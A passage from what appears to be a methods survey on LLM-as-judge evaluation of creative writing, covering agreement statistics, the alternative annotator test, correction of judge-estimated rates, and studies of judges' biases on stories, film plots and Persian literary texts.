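| A | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |

The judge's average score for each model exactly matches the human average, so its system-level agreement is perfect. But whenever people rate one of a model's stories above another, the judge rates it lower. Across all 12 stories, its Pearson correlation with people is only 0.14. The judge could be used to rank the models, but not to choose model A's best story, because it gives its highest score to the one people rated worst.

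Real errors are usually more random than this, and averaging reduces them. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, it will put two stories that truly differ by half a point in the right order about 64% of the time. If two models differ by half a point and the judge scores 100 stories from each, it will almost always rank the models correctly. This assumes the errors are independent, so averaging would not remove a bias such as a preference for one model's style.

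*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two levels on a task that requires inferring unstated meaning. Five models each wrote one sentence for each of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers, explaining what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and trained people rated a sample of 60, with three raters for each.

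The judge's ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, which is not statistically significant with so few models (p = 0.28). Both rankings had Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom two places, but the judge put GPT-5.1, the human raters' favourite, third. Han and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to eliminating weak models than to replacing people. That seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. A random ranking would have the same bottom two one time in ten, the human averages cover only 12 sentences per model, and Gemini's sentences often broke off in the middle, which is an easy fault to spot.

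When the judge erred on single sentences, it rewarded those that stayed close to the excerpt's topic and wording, while people wanted the right inference. In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the excerpt did not state the astonishment. In another, the speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave that 2.22, but the judge gave it 5.

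The judge's coherence score shows that model averages can be misleading. It had the highest correlation with people's overall ranking of the models (0.67), but 59 of the 60 sampled sentences got full marks. The five models' averages lay between 4.88 and 5.00, so their ranking depended on the rare sentences that lost marks, and the score was almost useless for telling one sentence from another.

### The alternative annotator test

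None of these measures gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test that does. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works like this:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each text, measure how close the judge and the left-out rater each come to the remaining raters. With yes-or-no answers, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer. With numerical scores, it is based on the root-mean-square distance from their scores.
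3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin, ε, from the rater's share, because the judge is so much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's reduced share. If it is, the judge "beats" that rater.
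6. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
7. Divide the number of raters beaten by the total. The judge passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

Step 5 is usually a paired t-test:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the rater's share minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of the difference from text to text, and n is the number of texts. A large negative t is evidence for the judge. The margin is highest for experts because their time costs the most, which makes an expert easier to replace than a crowdworker with the same record. A researcher can choose a smaller margin if the judge's mistakes would be costly.

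### An example with three raters

Suppose three experts and a judge each read 100 stories and answer yes or no to whether the ending feels earned. The judge and the left-out expert tie on a story if they give the same answer or if the other two experts disagree with each other. The left-out expert therefore does better only when the judge disagrees with all three experts, and the judge does better only when the left-out expert disagrees with the judge and the other two experts.

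Say the judge is alone in its answer on 16 stories. Ana is alone on 2, Ben on 8 and Cleo on 12.

| Expert left out | Judge at least as close | Expert at least as close | p-value with ε = 0.2 | Judge beats the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 98% | 0.070 | no |
| Ben | 84% | 92% | 0.008 | yes |
| Cleo | 84% | 88% | 0.002 | yes |

For Ben, d̄ is 0.92 − 0.84 = 0.08 and s is 0.486, so t = (0.08 − 0.2) / (0.486 / 10) = −2.47. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Only Cleo's and Ben's are low enough, so the winning rate is 2/3 and the judge passes.

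The judge passes even though all three experts were closer to their colleagues than it was, because "beating" a rater means only that the judge is not worse by more than the margin. This judge would beat nobody if the margin were 0.1, or if it stayed at 0.2 but there were only 50 stories with the same proportions. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing judges by the average of the figures in the second column, here 0.84, which doesn't depend on the margin or systematically rise with the number of texts.

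### What a pass leaves open

Passing this test supports using the judge to replace one rater, but not a panel. In Han and colleagues' study, a single rater's reliability was 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, while the reliability of three raters' average was 0.74 to 0.78. A judge that only matched one of those raters would be a poor substitute for all three.

A judge can also pass without telling good texts from bad ones. On SummEval's consistency criterion, Mistral 7B beat all three experts although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs, while GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.62, beat none. About 89% of the summaries had a majority score of 5, and Mistral gave a 5 to 97% of them, so it usually matched the experts exactly. GPT-4o ranked the summaries much more like the experts did, but it scored more harshly, giving a 5 only about a third of the time.

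The same thing could easily happen when researchers test a judge for contradictions. Suppose a judge marks every conversation as free of contradictions, and all three raters agree on a contradiction in only 5 of 100. The judge disagrees with all three raters on only those five, so with a margin of 0.2 it beats each of them without ever finding a contradiction. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rare labels, which would reveal the problem, as would reporting the share of real contradictions the judge catches.

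A judge's results on one criterion are a poor guide to its results on another. GPT-4o beat all three experts on the coherence of the SummEval summaries but none of them on consistency, fluency or relevance. Results also depend on the prompt. Adding four scored examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised its average winning rate on SummEval from 0 to 0.77. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had agreed well with people, none of the six models in the main experiment beat any expert.

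A pass is hardest to interpret when the human raters agree poorly with one another. Random disagreement usually makes it harder for a judge to pass, because the remaining raters give it no clear standard to match. But a judge may also pass because the raters it replaces are so weak. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a successor to the test that also works when different people rate different texts. The new test repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, swaps one for the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the swap does not significantly risk increasing disagreement by more than 10%.

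In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but started to pass below that. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. When agreement is near zero, a pass means only that replacing a rater would change little, because the raters' scores had little in common. Another simulation divided raters into a large group and a small one with different standards. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, so a judge can pass even if it agrees poorly with a minority. If readers of experimental fiction are a small part of the panel, the researcher needs to test the judge against their ratings separately.

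There is some evidence that the newer test picks out good raters. On a set of images with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. On 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt. The 47% is probably higher than prompts chosen in advance would achieve, because they picked the best prompts using the same data.

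### A creativity benchmark whose judges all passed

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the alternative annotator test to approve AI judges for a creativity benchmark. The benchmark combines eight existing tasks, such as inventing uses for a bottle, writing stories, and solving coding problems without the usual techniques. Five of the eight need an AI judge. The researchers kept a subjective criterion only if the human raters had a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.4 and the judge passed the test.

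The researchers dropped the criteria that failed, so every judge they kept had passed. One dropped criterion was originality on a set of Torrance-style questions, where people agreed too little. The researchers also tried several judges in a fixed order: Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4.1, then the average of the two, then the judge from the task's original paper. Each additional judge tried on the same ratings raises the chance that one passes by luck.

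Qwen2.5-72B passed on the first attempt on the TTCW, but only five of the 14 questions remained: original theme, freedom from clichés, original form, diverse perspectives and an earned ending. The question about subtext is not among them, even though the experts agreed well on it, so the judge presumably failed on that question.

This seems to conflict with the near-chance agreement between AI judges and experts on the TTCW in 2023. Part of the explanation is that Hou and colleagues used a newer judge and a different prompt, which included one example of a story that passed the question and one that failed. Another part is that they kept only five of the 14 questions. GPT-4's average kappa on those five was already 0.13 in 2023, compared with 0.035 on all 14.

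The larger difference is probably in what the two studies measured. The 2023 kappas covered all 48 stories, while Hou and colleagues left out the 12 from *The New Yorker*. For the remaining 36 stories, Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts answered "no" to these five questions 86% of the time. A judge that always answered "no" would have a kappa of 0, but it could still pass the alternative annotator test.

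On original form, the experts gave only 4 "yes" answers out of 108, so at most one story can have received three. On original theme they gave 11, so at most three stories can have received three. If the three answers to each story count as three raters, a judge that always said "no" would pass on both questions with the margin of 0.2 that Hou and colleagues used. They encourage "no" answers by prompting the judge for an "extra harsh" decision and adding that "most answers should be negative". The pass is therefore compatible with the near-zero kappas of 2023.

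Qwen passed half of GPT-4.1's stories on form and all 12 of DeepSeek-V3's on their endings, so it was not simply answering "no" when it scored newer models. But the experts had accepted only 20% of the endings in the test set, so the test is weak evidence of whether they would accept all of DeepSeek's. The sample was also small, since each of the ten TTCW experts had rated only about 11 of these stories and Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 texts per rater. Calculating kappa for each question on new stories with a more even mix of "yes" and "no" answers would give much better evidence of whether this judge can apply the TTCW.

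### Correcting a measured rate

Often the goal is to estimate a rate, such as how many of a chatbot's conversations contain a contradiction. A judge's errors distort this rate, but a researcher who knows how often they happen can correct for them. The calculation needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of contradictory conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound conversations it clears:

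true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 15% of conversations, catches 70% of the contradictory ones and passes 90% of the consistent ones, the true rate of contradictory conversations is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.60, or about 8%. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 83 contain a contradiction, and the judge flags 58 of them. It also flags 92 of the 917 consistent ones, for a total of 150. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which 92 flags are wrong.

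The estimated true rate is very sensitive to the judge's specificity, the share of sound conversations it clears. The estimate is 11% if specificity is 92% and 5% if it is 88%. At 85%, false alarms would account for every flag.

The confidence interval for the true rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the sensitivity comes from 50 contradictory conversations, the specificity from 200 sound ones, and the flagged rate from 1,000 new ones. The 95% interval is then roughly 1% to 16%. Running the judge on 10,000 new conversations would narrow it only to about 2% to 15%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 sound conversations. Having people check more sound conversations would narrow it much more.

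The judge's error rates also have to come from conversations like the ones being measured. Contradictions that a researcher plants may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high and the corrected rate too low. If the judge is more lenient towards one chatbot than another, each chatbot needs its own error rates.

### Combining many judge scores with a few human ones

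A similar correction works for average scores. Calderon and colleagues point to several methods, including prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a judge scores 2,100 stories for originality and experts score a random 100 of them. On those 100, the experts average 2.8 and the judge averages 3.3, so the judge's scores are half a point too high on average. If the judge averages 3.4 on the other 2,000, the corrected estimate is 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9.

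The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the half-point correction, so it remains valid even if the judge is bad. A bad judge just doesn't make it much narrower. A later version, PPI++, reduces the weight of the judge's scores when they predict the human scores poorly. With the best weight, n human scores give the same precision as

n / (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

human scores without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge and the experts on single texts, and N is the number of texts that only the judge scored. With n = 100 and N = 2,000, the gain depends heavily on r:

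| Correlation between judge and experts | 100 expert scores are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 260 |
| 0.9 | 440 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings saves almost no human work, however many stories it scores. Agreement with human raters on individual stories therefore matters, even though the goal is only to estimate an average score.

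The stories the experts score have to be a random sample, or at least one where the researcher knows each story's chance of selection. Gligorić and colleagues (2024) use the second option to have people label more of the texts the model is unsure about, since it is most likely to be wrong on those. If the experts score whichever stories look interesting, the difference between their scores and the judge's may not apply to the rest, and the confidence interval is no longer valid.

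## How closely AI judges match people on creativity

An AI judge saves little human work unless its scores correlate highly with people's, and for creative writing the correlation is usually low. But results vary widely. In some studies the judge does barely better than chance, while in others it puts about three-quarters of story pairs in the same order as readers do. Some of this variation comes from the judges, but much of it comes from the texts, the raters and how researchers turned scores into results.

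### A judge that gave every AI story full marks

In August 2026, Tutone and colleagues compared an AI judge with human raters on 200 short stories. People had posted half of them on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each for other prompts from the same forum. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Neither the judge nor the raters were told who had written each story.

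| Criterion | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

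The judge gave AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 criteria. People did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. The paper concludes that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing.

On overall creativity, the judge scored AI stories 0.10 points higher than human ones, and people scored them 0.11 points higher. Only the judge's difference is statistically significant, but that is because its scores hardly varied, so it is weak evidence that the judge favors AI stories more than people do. The judge's preference may still be stronger than the 0.10-point difference, since no AI story could score above 5.

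The bias is much clearer for novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 points and people's was 0.15. For surprise, the judge slightly favoured the AI stories, while people slightly favoured the human ones. The judge seems to have preferred AI writing in general. It was not favouring its own work, because none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama model.

One possible reason is that the judge gives higher scores to predictable text. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the next word. On every criterion, the judge tended to give higher scores to stories with lower perplexity, and the correlation was strongest for originality and novelty. The pattern also appeared among the human stories alone, so it isn't just a result of AI stories being more predictable and scoring higher. It did not appear among the AI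 stories alone, but their scores barely varied.

### How well the same judge ranked human stories

Besides being too generous to AI stories, the judge agreed only weakly with people on how to rank the human ones. Across the 100 human stories, its rank correlation with people (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.23 for creativity. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.01 for surprise. The creativity correlation can't be calculated for the AI stories because they all got the same score.

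Even the 0.23 depends on very few stories. An average of 4.90 means the judge deducted only about ten points in total from 100 human stories. It gave most of them full marks, so it could not distinguish good stories from excellent ones.

The judge's prompt probably contributed to this. It used the same anchors for every criterion, and a 5 required only clear evidence of the quality. These anchors suit elaboration better than creativity because a judge can point to details in the text, which may be why elaboration had the highest correlation. The judge also had to give the score before the justification, and it wasn't shown the writing prompt, although "usefulness" was defined partly by whether the story is a valid response to that prompt.

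The stories averaged only about 2.2 human ratings each, mostly from untrained volunteers, so even a better judge might have correlated only modestly with those ratings. But noise in the human ratings can't explain why the judge gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for creativity.

The study used only one judge, so it can't show how common the problem is. Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, and other models or more demanding anchors could produce very different scores.

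### A cutoff that almost no story passed

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested a different judge and found the opposite preference. They used 300 film plots, half written by people and half by language models. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first discussed each plot's strengths and weaknesses, then scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including logic and originality. Each score had its own description; a 4 for originality, for example, meant "refreshingly different with clever elements". The human plots averaged 2.69 and the AI plots 2.02.

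Yet the paper reports an accuracy of only 0.51 on these plots, where guessing would give 0.50. It counted a plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all of them human-written. The judge therefore got 153 of the 300 plots right, made up of those three and all 150 AI plots, and missed the other 147 human plots.

The low accuracy comes mostly from the cutoff, which didn't account for how harshly the judge scored. The scores had standard deviations of 0.76 for human plots and 0.55 for AI plots. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen human plot would score higher than a randomly chosen AI plot about 76% of the time, and a cutoff halfway between the two averages would classify about 70% of plots correctly. The 70% estimate is slightly high because it uses the same plots to choose the cutoff, but it is well above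 chance.

The labels are a bigger problem. Lu and colleagues labelled every human plot "creative" and every AI plot "uncreative". They justified this with earlier evidence that the AI plots had less varied story arcs and worse pacing. They also had 18 people compare 100 pairs, and these people chose the human plot in 88. The labels are therefore reasonable on average, but a judge with the same taste as those people would be marked wrong on 12 of the 100 pairs. A judge that marked down anything that sounded like AI could get a perfect score without recognising creativity.

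In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues checked whether the judge scores the idea or the way someone tells it. They collected summaries of the same films from Wikipedia and two websites that give away film endings. The judge's average score was 2.85 for two of the sources and 2.65 for the third. This 0.2-point gap is small compared with the usual spread between plots, so retelling a plot seems to change its score only slightly, though Lu and colleagues count the gap as an inconsistency.

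### Instability on problem-solving tasks

The researchers also tested reliability on another set of texts, in which someone solves a practical problem with everyday objects. When they changed the question from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 20 solutions three times each. It gave the same verdict all three times for only 40% of them, and more than half of those verdicts were wrong.

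These are serious failures, but the second test had only 20 cases. Eight were stable, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 61%. Neither test used stories, so the figures don't show how often a judge's verdict on a plot would change.

Lu and colleagues also tested judges on research papers, using the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected conference submissions. The judge's scores for a paper's contribution had a correlation of only 0.16 with the reviewers' scores. The best judge they tried, GPT-4o, reached 0.23. Low agreement is less surprising here than it would be for a film plot, because judging whether research is new requires knowing the field, and the reviewers had the whole paper rather than just the introduction.

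### Choosing between two human-written stories

Asking which of two stories is better avoids the cutoff and prevents the judge from giving everything a 5. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts. The correct answer in each pair is the story with more upvotes.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers restricted which pairs they used. Every story had at least ten upvotes, and the gap between the two had to be at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so it could not have won just by being online longer. The longer story won in 65% of pairs before any correction, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

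Of the ten prompted judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the upvotes most often, on 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 got 71% and GPT-4.1 got 70%, while the smallest models got 58% to 66%. Models that the researchers trained on other Reddit stories reached 78%. With this many pairs, chance is unlikely to explain their five-point lead over Claude.

The 73% agreement is respectable, but it measures popularity with Reddit users more than creativity. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a good joke. Some of the prompts they tried asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes. They also trained a very simple model on 32 features, such as whether a story is told in the first person, and it picked the winner in 61% of held-out pairs. A judge can therefore achieve some of this agreement by recognising what this community usually likes.

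Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have had an advantage because it could have seen some of the test stories in training, possibly with signs of how readers received them. The stories date from 2023 onwards, and Lu and colleagues give October 2024 as the end of the model's training data. They don't measure how much this matters.

The trained models' lead also disappeared on other kinds of writing. On five benchmarks of mostly AI-written or edited text, the best of them scored 47% to 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. One of the four used stories from the TTCW study, where the model agreed with the labels on 68 of 144 pairs. A high score on Reddit stories therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognise good writing elsewhere.

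### Choosing between two AI-written texts

The same researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 of the prompts, 64 per prompt. Their trained model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowdworkers compared the two. The crowdworkers agreed with the model's choice only 56% of the time, even though the two stories were the extremes of a large group. Fein and colleagues add in the paper's 2025 preprint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had agreed with readers on 73% of the human-written pairs, performed at chance on the new stories.

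WritingPreferenceBench, the collection of creative pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, gives a similar result on a larger scale. Twenty language models wrote all of its texts, and trained evaluators chose the better one in each pair. The judges it compares are prompted language models and two types of reward model, which are trained to predict which text people will prefer. One type outputs only a score, and the other writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

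| Type of judge | Number of models | Average, English | Average, Chinese | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Reward model that outputs a score | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Reward model that reasons first | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 81.8% |

The paper's summary reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason before choosing, but only one of the three reached it, and only in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. Explicit reasoning can't explain the difference between them, because all three do it. The figures for models that output a score may also be unreliable, because two of the four have identical English accuracy in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

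Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either. Claude 4 Opus got 61.0% in English with its thinking mode on, and OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% with high reasoning effort. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, scored highest, at 68.7%.

The averages combine very different genres. On fiction alone, the 14 prompted judges averaged 53% in English but 66% in Chinese. The Chinese pairs may have been easier to judge because the two texts typically differed by two points on the evaluators' four-point scale, compared with one point in English. But on Chinese promotional writing, such as advertisements and speeches, the judges averaged only 37.5%, and all scored below 50%. Random guessing would not produce this result, so the judges must have shared a preference that the evaluators did not. The near-chance average therefore partly combines real agreement in some genres with systematic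 disagreement in others.

The newer judges in LongJudgeBench did only slightly better on a sample of these pairs. WritingPreferenceBench may also have matched the lengths of its texts fairly loosely. The preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so a preference for length may have raised or lowered some judges' scores.

### Short ideas

AI judges and people seem to agree more when scoring brief ideas than when scoring stories. In the Alternative Uses Task, a standard test of creative thinking, the aim is to suggest unusual uses for an object such as a fork or a tin can. In September 2026, Moon, Cho and colleagues used it in *Breaking Homogeneity* to test whether giving a model more varied personas makes its ideas more creative. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reportedly had correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 with human scores, compared with 0.67 to 0.84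 between people. On these figures, the judge falls slightly short of the agreement between people, but by much less than Llama 3.3 did on stories.

The task itself probably helps AI judges agree with people. Everyone judges uses for the same object, and most people know its common uses. A judge doesn't need much literary taste to recognise that using a tin can to hold pencils is an obvious idea. An idea of a few words also has no pacing, characters or prose style to distract from its originality.

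Researchers can also estimate originality without a judge, by measuring how far an idea's meaning is from a list of common uses. Moon and colleagues used both methods, and the two measures moved together. Between the plainest creative prompt and the most elaborate one, the average distance rose from 10.8 to 17.7 and the judge's creativity score rose from 2.72 to 3.39, while usefulness fell from 4.30 to 3.38.

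However, a nonsense word can increase an idea's measured distance from the common uses without making the idea more original. As a control, the researchers prompted the model with personas full of made-up words, and it produced uses like "shield from nasnorn rain". They had to delete such words before measuring.

### Very short literary texts

AI judges don't always agree well with people, even when the texts are short. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. One reads, in English, "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". People wrote half the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Five people rated each text from 1 to 3 on six criteria, and seven AI judges answered the same questionnaire. The table shows the judges' average Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

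| Criterion | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges matched people best on criteria with a fairly specific definition and worst on how moving or attractive a text was. This could mean that models can't predict emotional reactions, but the human raters may also have agreed less with one another on those two qualities, which would limit how closely any judge could match them.

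More elaborate methods didn't help much. The researchers tried adding scored examples to the prompt, taking a majority vote from three judges, and having three judges discuss their scores before finalising them. For creativity, the correlations were between 0.31 and 0.42, and the highest came from a vote among the three weaker judges. Since the methods used different models, these small differences don't show that one method is better.

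The wording of the questions mattered much more. When the researchers paraphrased them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new fluency scores correlated at only 0.33 with its earlier ones, and its elaboration scores at 0.36. DeepSeek-V3's originality scores were more stable, at 0.64. If a judge's scores change this much after a paraphrase, they can't closely match people's scores under both wordings.

Simple formulas did surprisingly well on these texts. Modarres and colleagues estimated elaboration by counting the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "and". This count correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings and did significantly better than Claude on the human-written texts. With texts of one or two sentences, the raters may have been responding largely to length. For originality, the researchers multiplied a text's perplexity by how far its meaning was from other texts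 on the same topic. The result correlated at 0.45 with the human ratings, which was not significantly different from Claude's performance.

These formulas may not work on stories. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost all of the human ratings. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, correlated at just 0.07 with creativity. This may be because unusual phrasing can make a single line memorable but a whole story hard to follow.

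### Why the results differ so much

The studies use different measures, which makes them hard to compare. If two sets of scores are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of r, the share of pairs that they put in the same order is approximately

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.34 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 61% of pairs. The formula puts several other results on a common scale, but it doesn't work for Llama 3.3's scores because the model gave most stories the same score.

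| Study | Texts | Human standard | Judge | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Human and AI film plots | Human plots count as better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 76% |
| Fein and colleagues | Human-written stories | Reddit upvotes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| Modarres and colleagues | Human-written Persian texts | Five raters | Average of seven | about 61% |
| Modarres and colleagues | AI-written Persian texts | Five raters | Average of seven | about 56% |
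| *Beyond Correctness* | AI-written English texts | Trained evaluators | Average of 14 | 55.5% |

The source of the texts seems to matter most, and judges did worst when comparing AI-written texts with one another. Comparisons between sources are most reliable within a single study, where the raters and judges stay the same. Among the Persian texts, the correlation for creativity fell from 0.34 on human-written texts to 0.20 on AI-written ones, though the correlation for originality didn't fall. Claude's agreement with people also fell, from 73% to chance, on new AI stories, but the human standard had changed from upvotes to crowdworkers' choices.

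There are at least two possible explanations. Models may write stories too similar in quality for anyone to choose between them easily, or a judge may favor features that AI stories share and miss the differences that people care about. If the first explanation is right, people should also agree less with each other, so researchers could test it by reporting human agreement separately for human-written and AI-written texts. AI judges seem weakest at comparing models' writing, which is what many evaluations use them for.

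The evidence on whether judges prefer AI writing to human writing is more mixed. Llama 3.3 preferred AI stories to those of Reddit users, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred human film plots to AI ones. Judges such as DeepSeek-R1 also chose the *New Yorker* story over the AI version in about three-quarters of pairs. A likely reason is that the human texts differed in quality. A judge with a modest bias towards AI writing could still prefer a professional's clearly better story, but favour a polished AI story over an amateur's. The studies also used different judges and prompts, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the difference.

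The kind of rater affects both what an AI judge is compared against and how closely it can agree. An upvote count combines the reactions of many readers, so it can be a stable measure of what a community likes, much more so than an average of two or three volunteers' ratings. Matching expert ratings may require the judge to notice finer points of craft, which could be one reason for the near-chance agreement on the TTCW in 2023.

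The scoring format can make the same judge look good or bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 51% accurate on the film plots with a strict cutoff, but based on its scores, it would order about 76% of human–AI pairs correctly. Pairwise tests also tend to leave out texts with similar ratings. *LitBench* required a clear gap in upvotes, while a correlation covers every text, including those people rated almost the same. Some of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison may therefore come from easier pairs.

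Length has a less consistent effect. Stories seem harder to judge than uses for a tin can, but single-sentence Persian texts were not easier than stories. A shared task may matter more than short length, which would fit the earlier finding that people agreed more closely on the creativity of short texts when both texts answered the same visible prompt.

Most of the judges in these studies are from 2024 or 2025, and models have improved a lot since. In *LitBench*, larger models did much better than small ones, so newer models might do better still. But general ability did not reliably predict how well a model judged elsewhere. On the human-written Persian texts, GPT-5, the newest of the seven judges, was not the best on originality, fluency, elaboration or creativity. The best way to test a newer judge is to run it and an older one on the same human-rated stories with the same prompt, so that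 any change in agreement comes from the model.

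## Correcting or training a judge that disagrees with people

The right way to fix a judge that disagrees with people depends on the cause, which the judge's explanations often reveal. A researcher can start by reading the explanations for the texts where the judge and the human raters differ most, using only texts set aside for building the judge. Suppose the judge gives Mara's story a 4 for originality and people give it a 2. If the explanation quotes a line that isn't in the story, the score has no support. If it calls the rescue a "major unexpected turn", the judge applies that phrase differently from the raters. If the explanation is sensible but the judge scores nearly every story two points too high, the judge is too lenient. If the judge gives the story a 2 on the next run, the 4 may have been random error.

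| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too harsh or too generous | Rescale them using human scores | A wrong ranking |
| Scores have no basis in the text | Require quotations and check them | A bad reading of a real quotation |
| Scores vary at random | Average several runs or judges | Errors that the runs or judges share |
| The judge has the wrong idea of the criterion | Rewrite the rubric, or train the judge on human judgements | Any bias in those judgements |

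Rewriting the rubric is the easiest way to correct a judge that misapplies a criterion. For Mara's story, the researcher could add to the anchor that a rescue at sea doesn't count as a major unexpected turn.

### What rescaling can fix

Suppose people and two judges score four stories from 1 to 10.

| Story | People | Judge A | Judge A minus 3 | Judge B | Judge B minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
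| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Both judges score stories three points higher than people do on average. Subtracting 3 makes Judge A's scores match people's exactly. It also gives Judge B's scores the same average and spread as people's, but their correlation with people's scores stays at 0. Rescaling that keeps higher scores higher doesn't change how a judge ranks the stories. A linear regression predicting people's scores from Judge B's would give every story 4.5, the human average.

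Rescaling can change the ranking of stories only if each story has more than one score. For example, if a judge scores plot and style separately and people care mostly about plot, a regression can learn to give plot more weight.

### A fixed checklist with verified quotations

RULERS, the system that Hong and colleagues introduced in January 2026, combines several of these remedies without training the judge. It has three stages:

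1. **Fix the rubric.** A model turns the human-written rubric into a few traits, such as organisation and use of evidence, and 20 checklist items. It also writes score boundaries and rules for what counts as evidence. The system then locks this version and uses it for every text, because a model could produce a different checklist each time.
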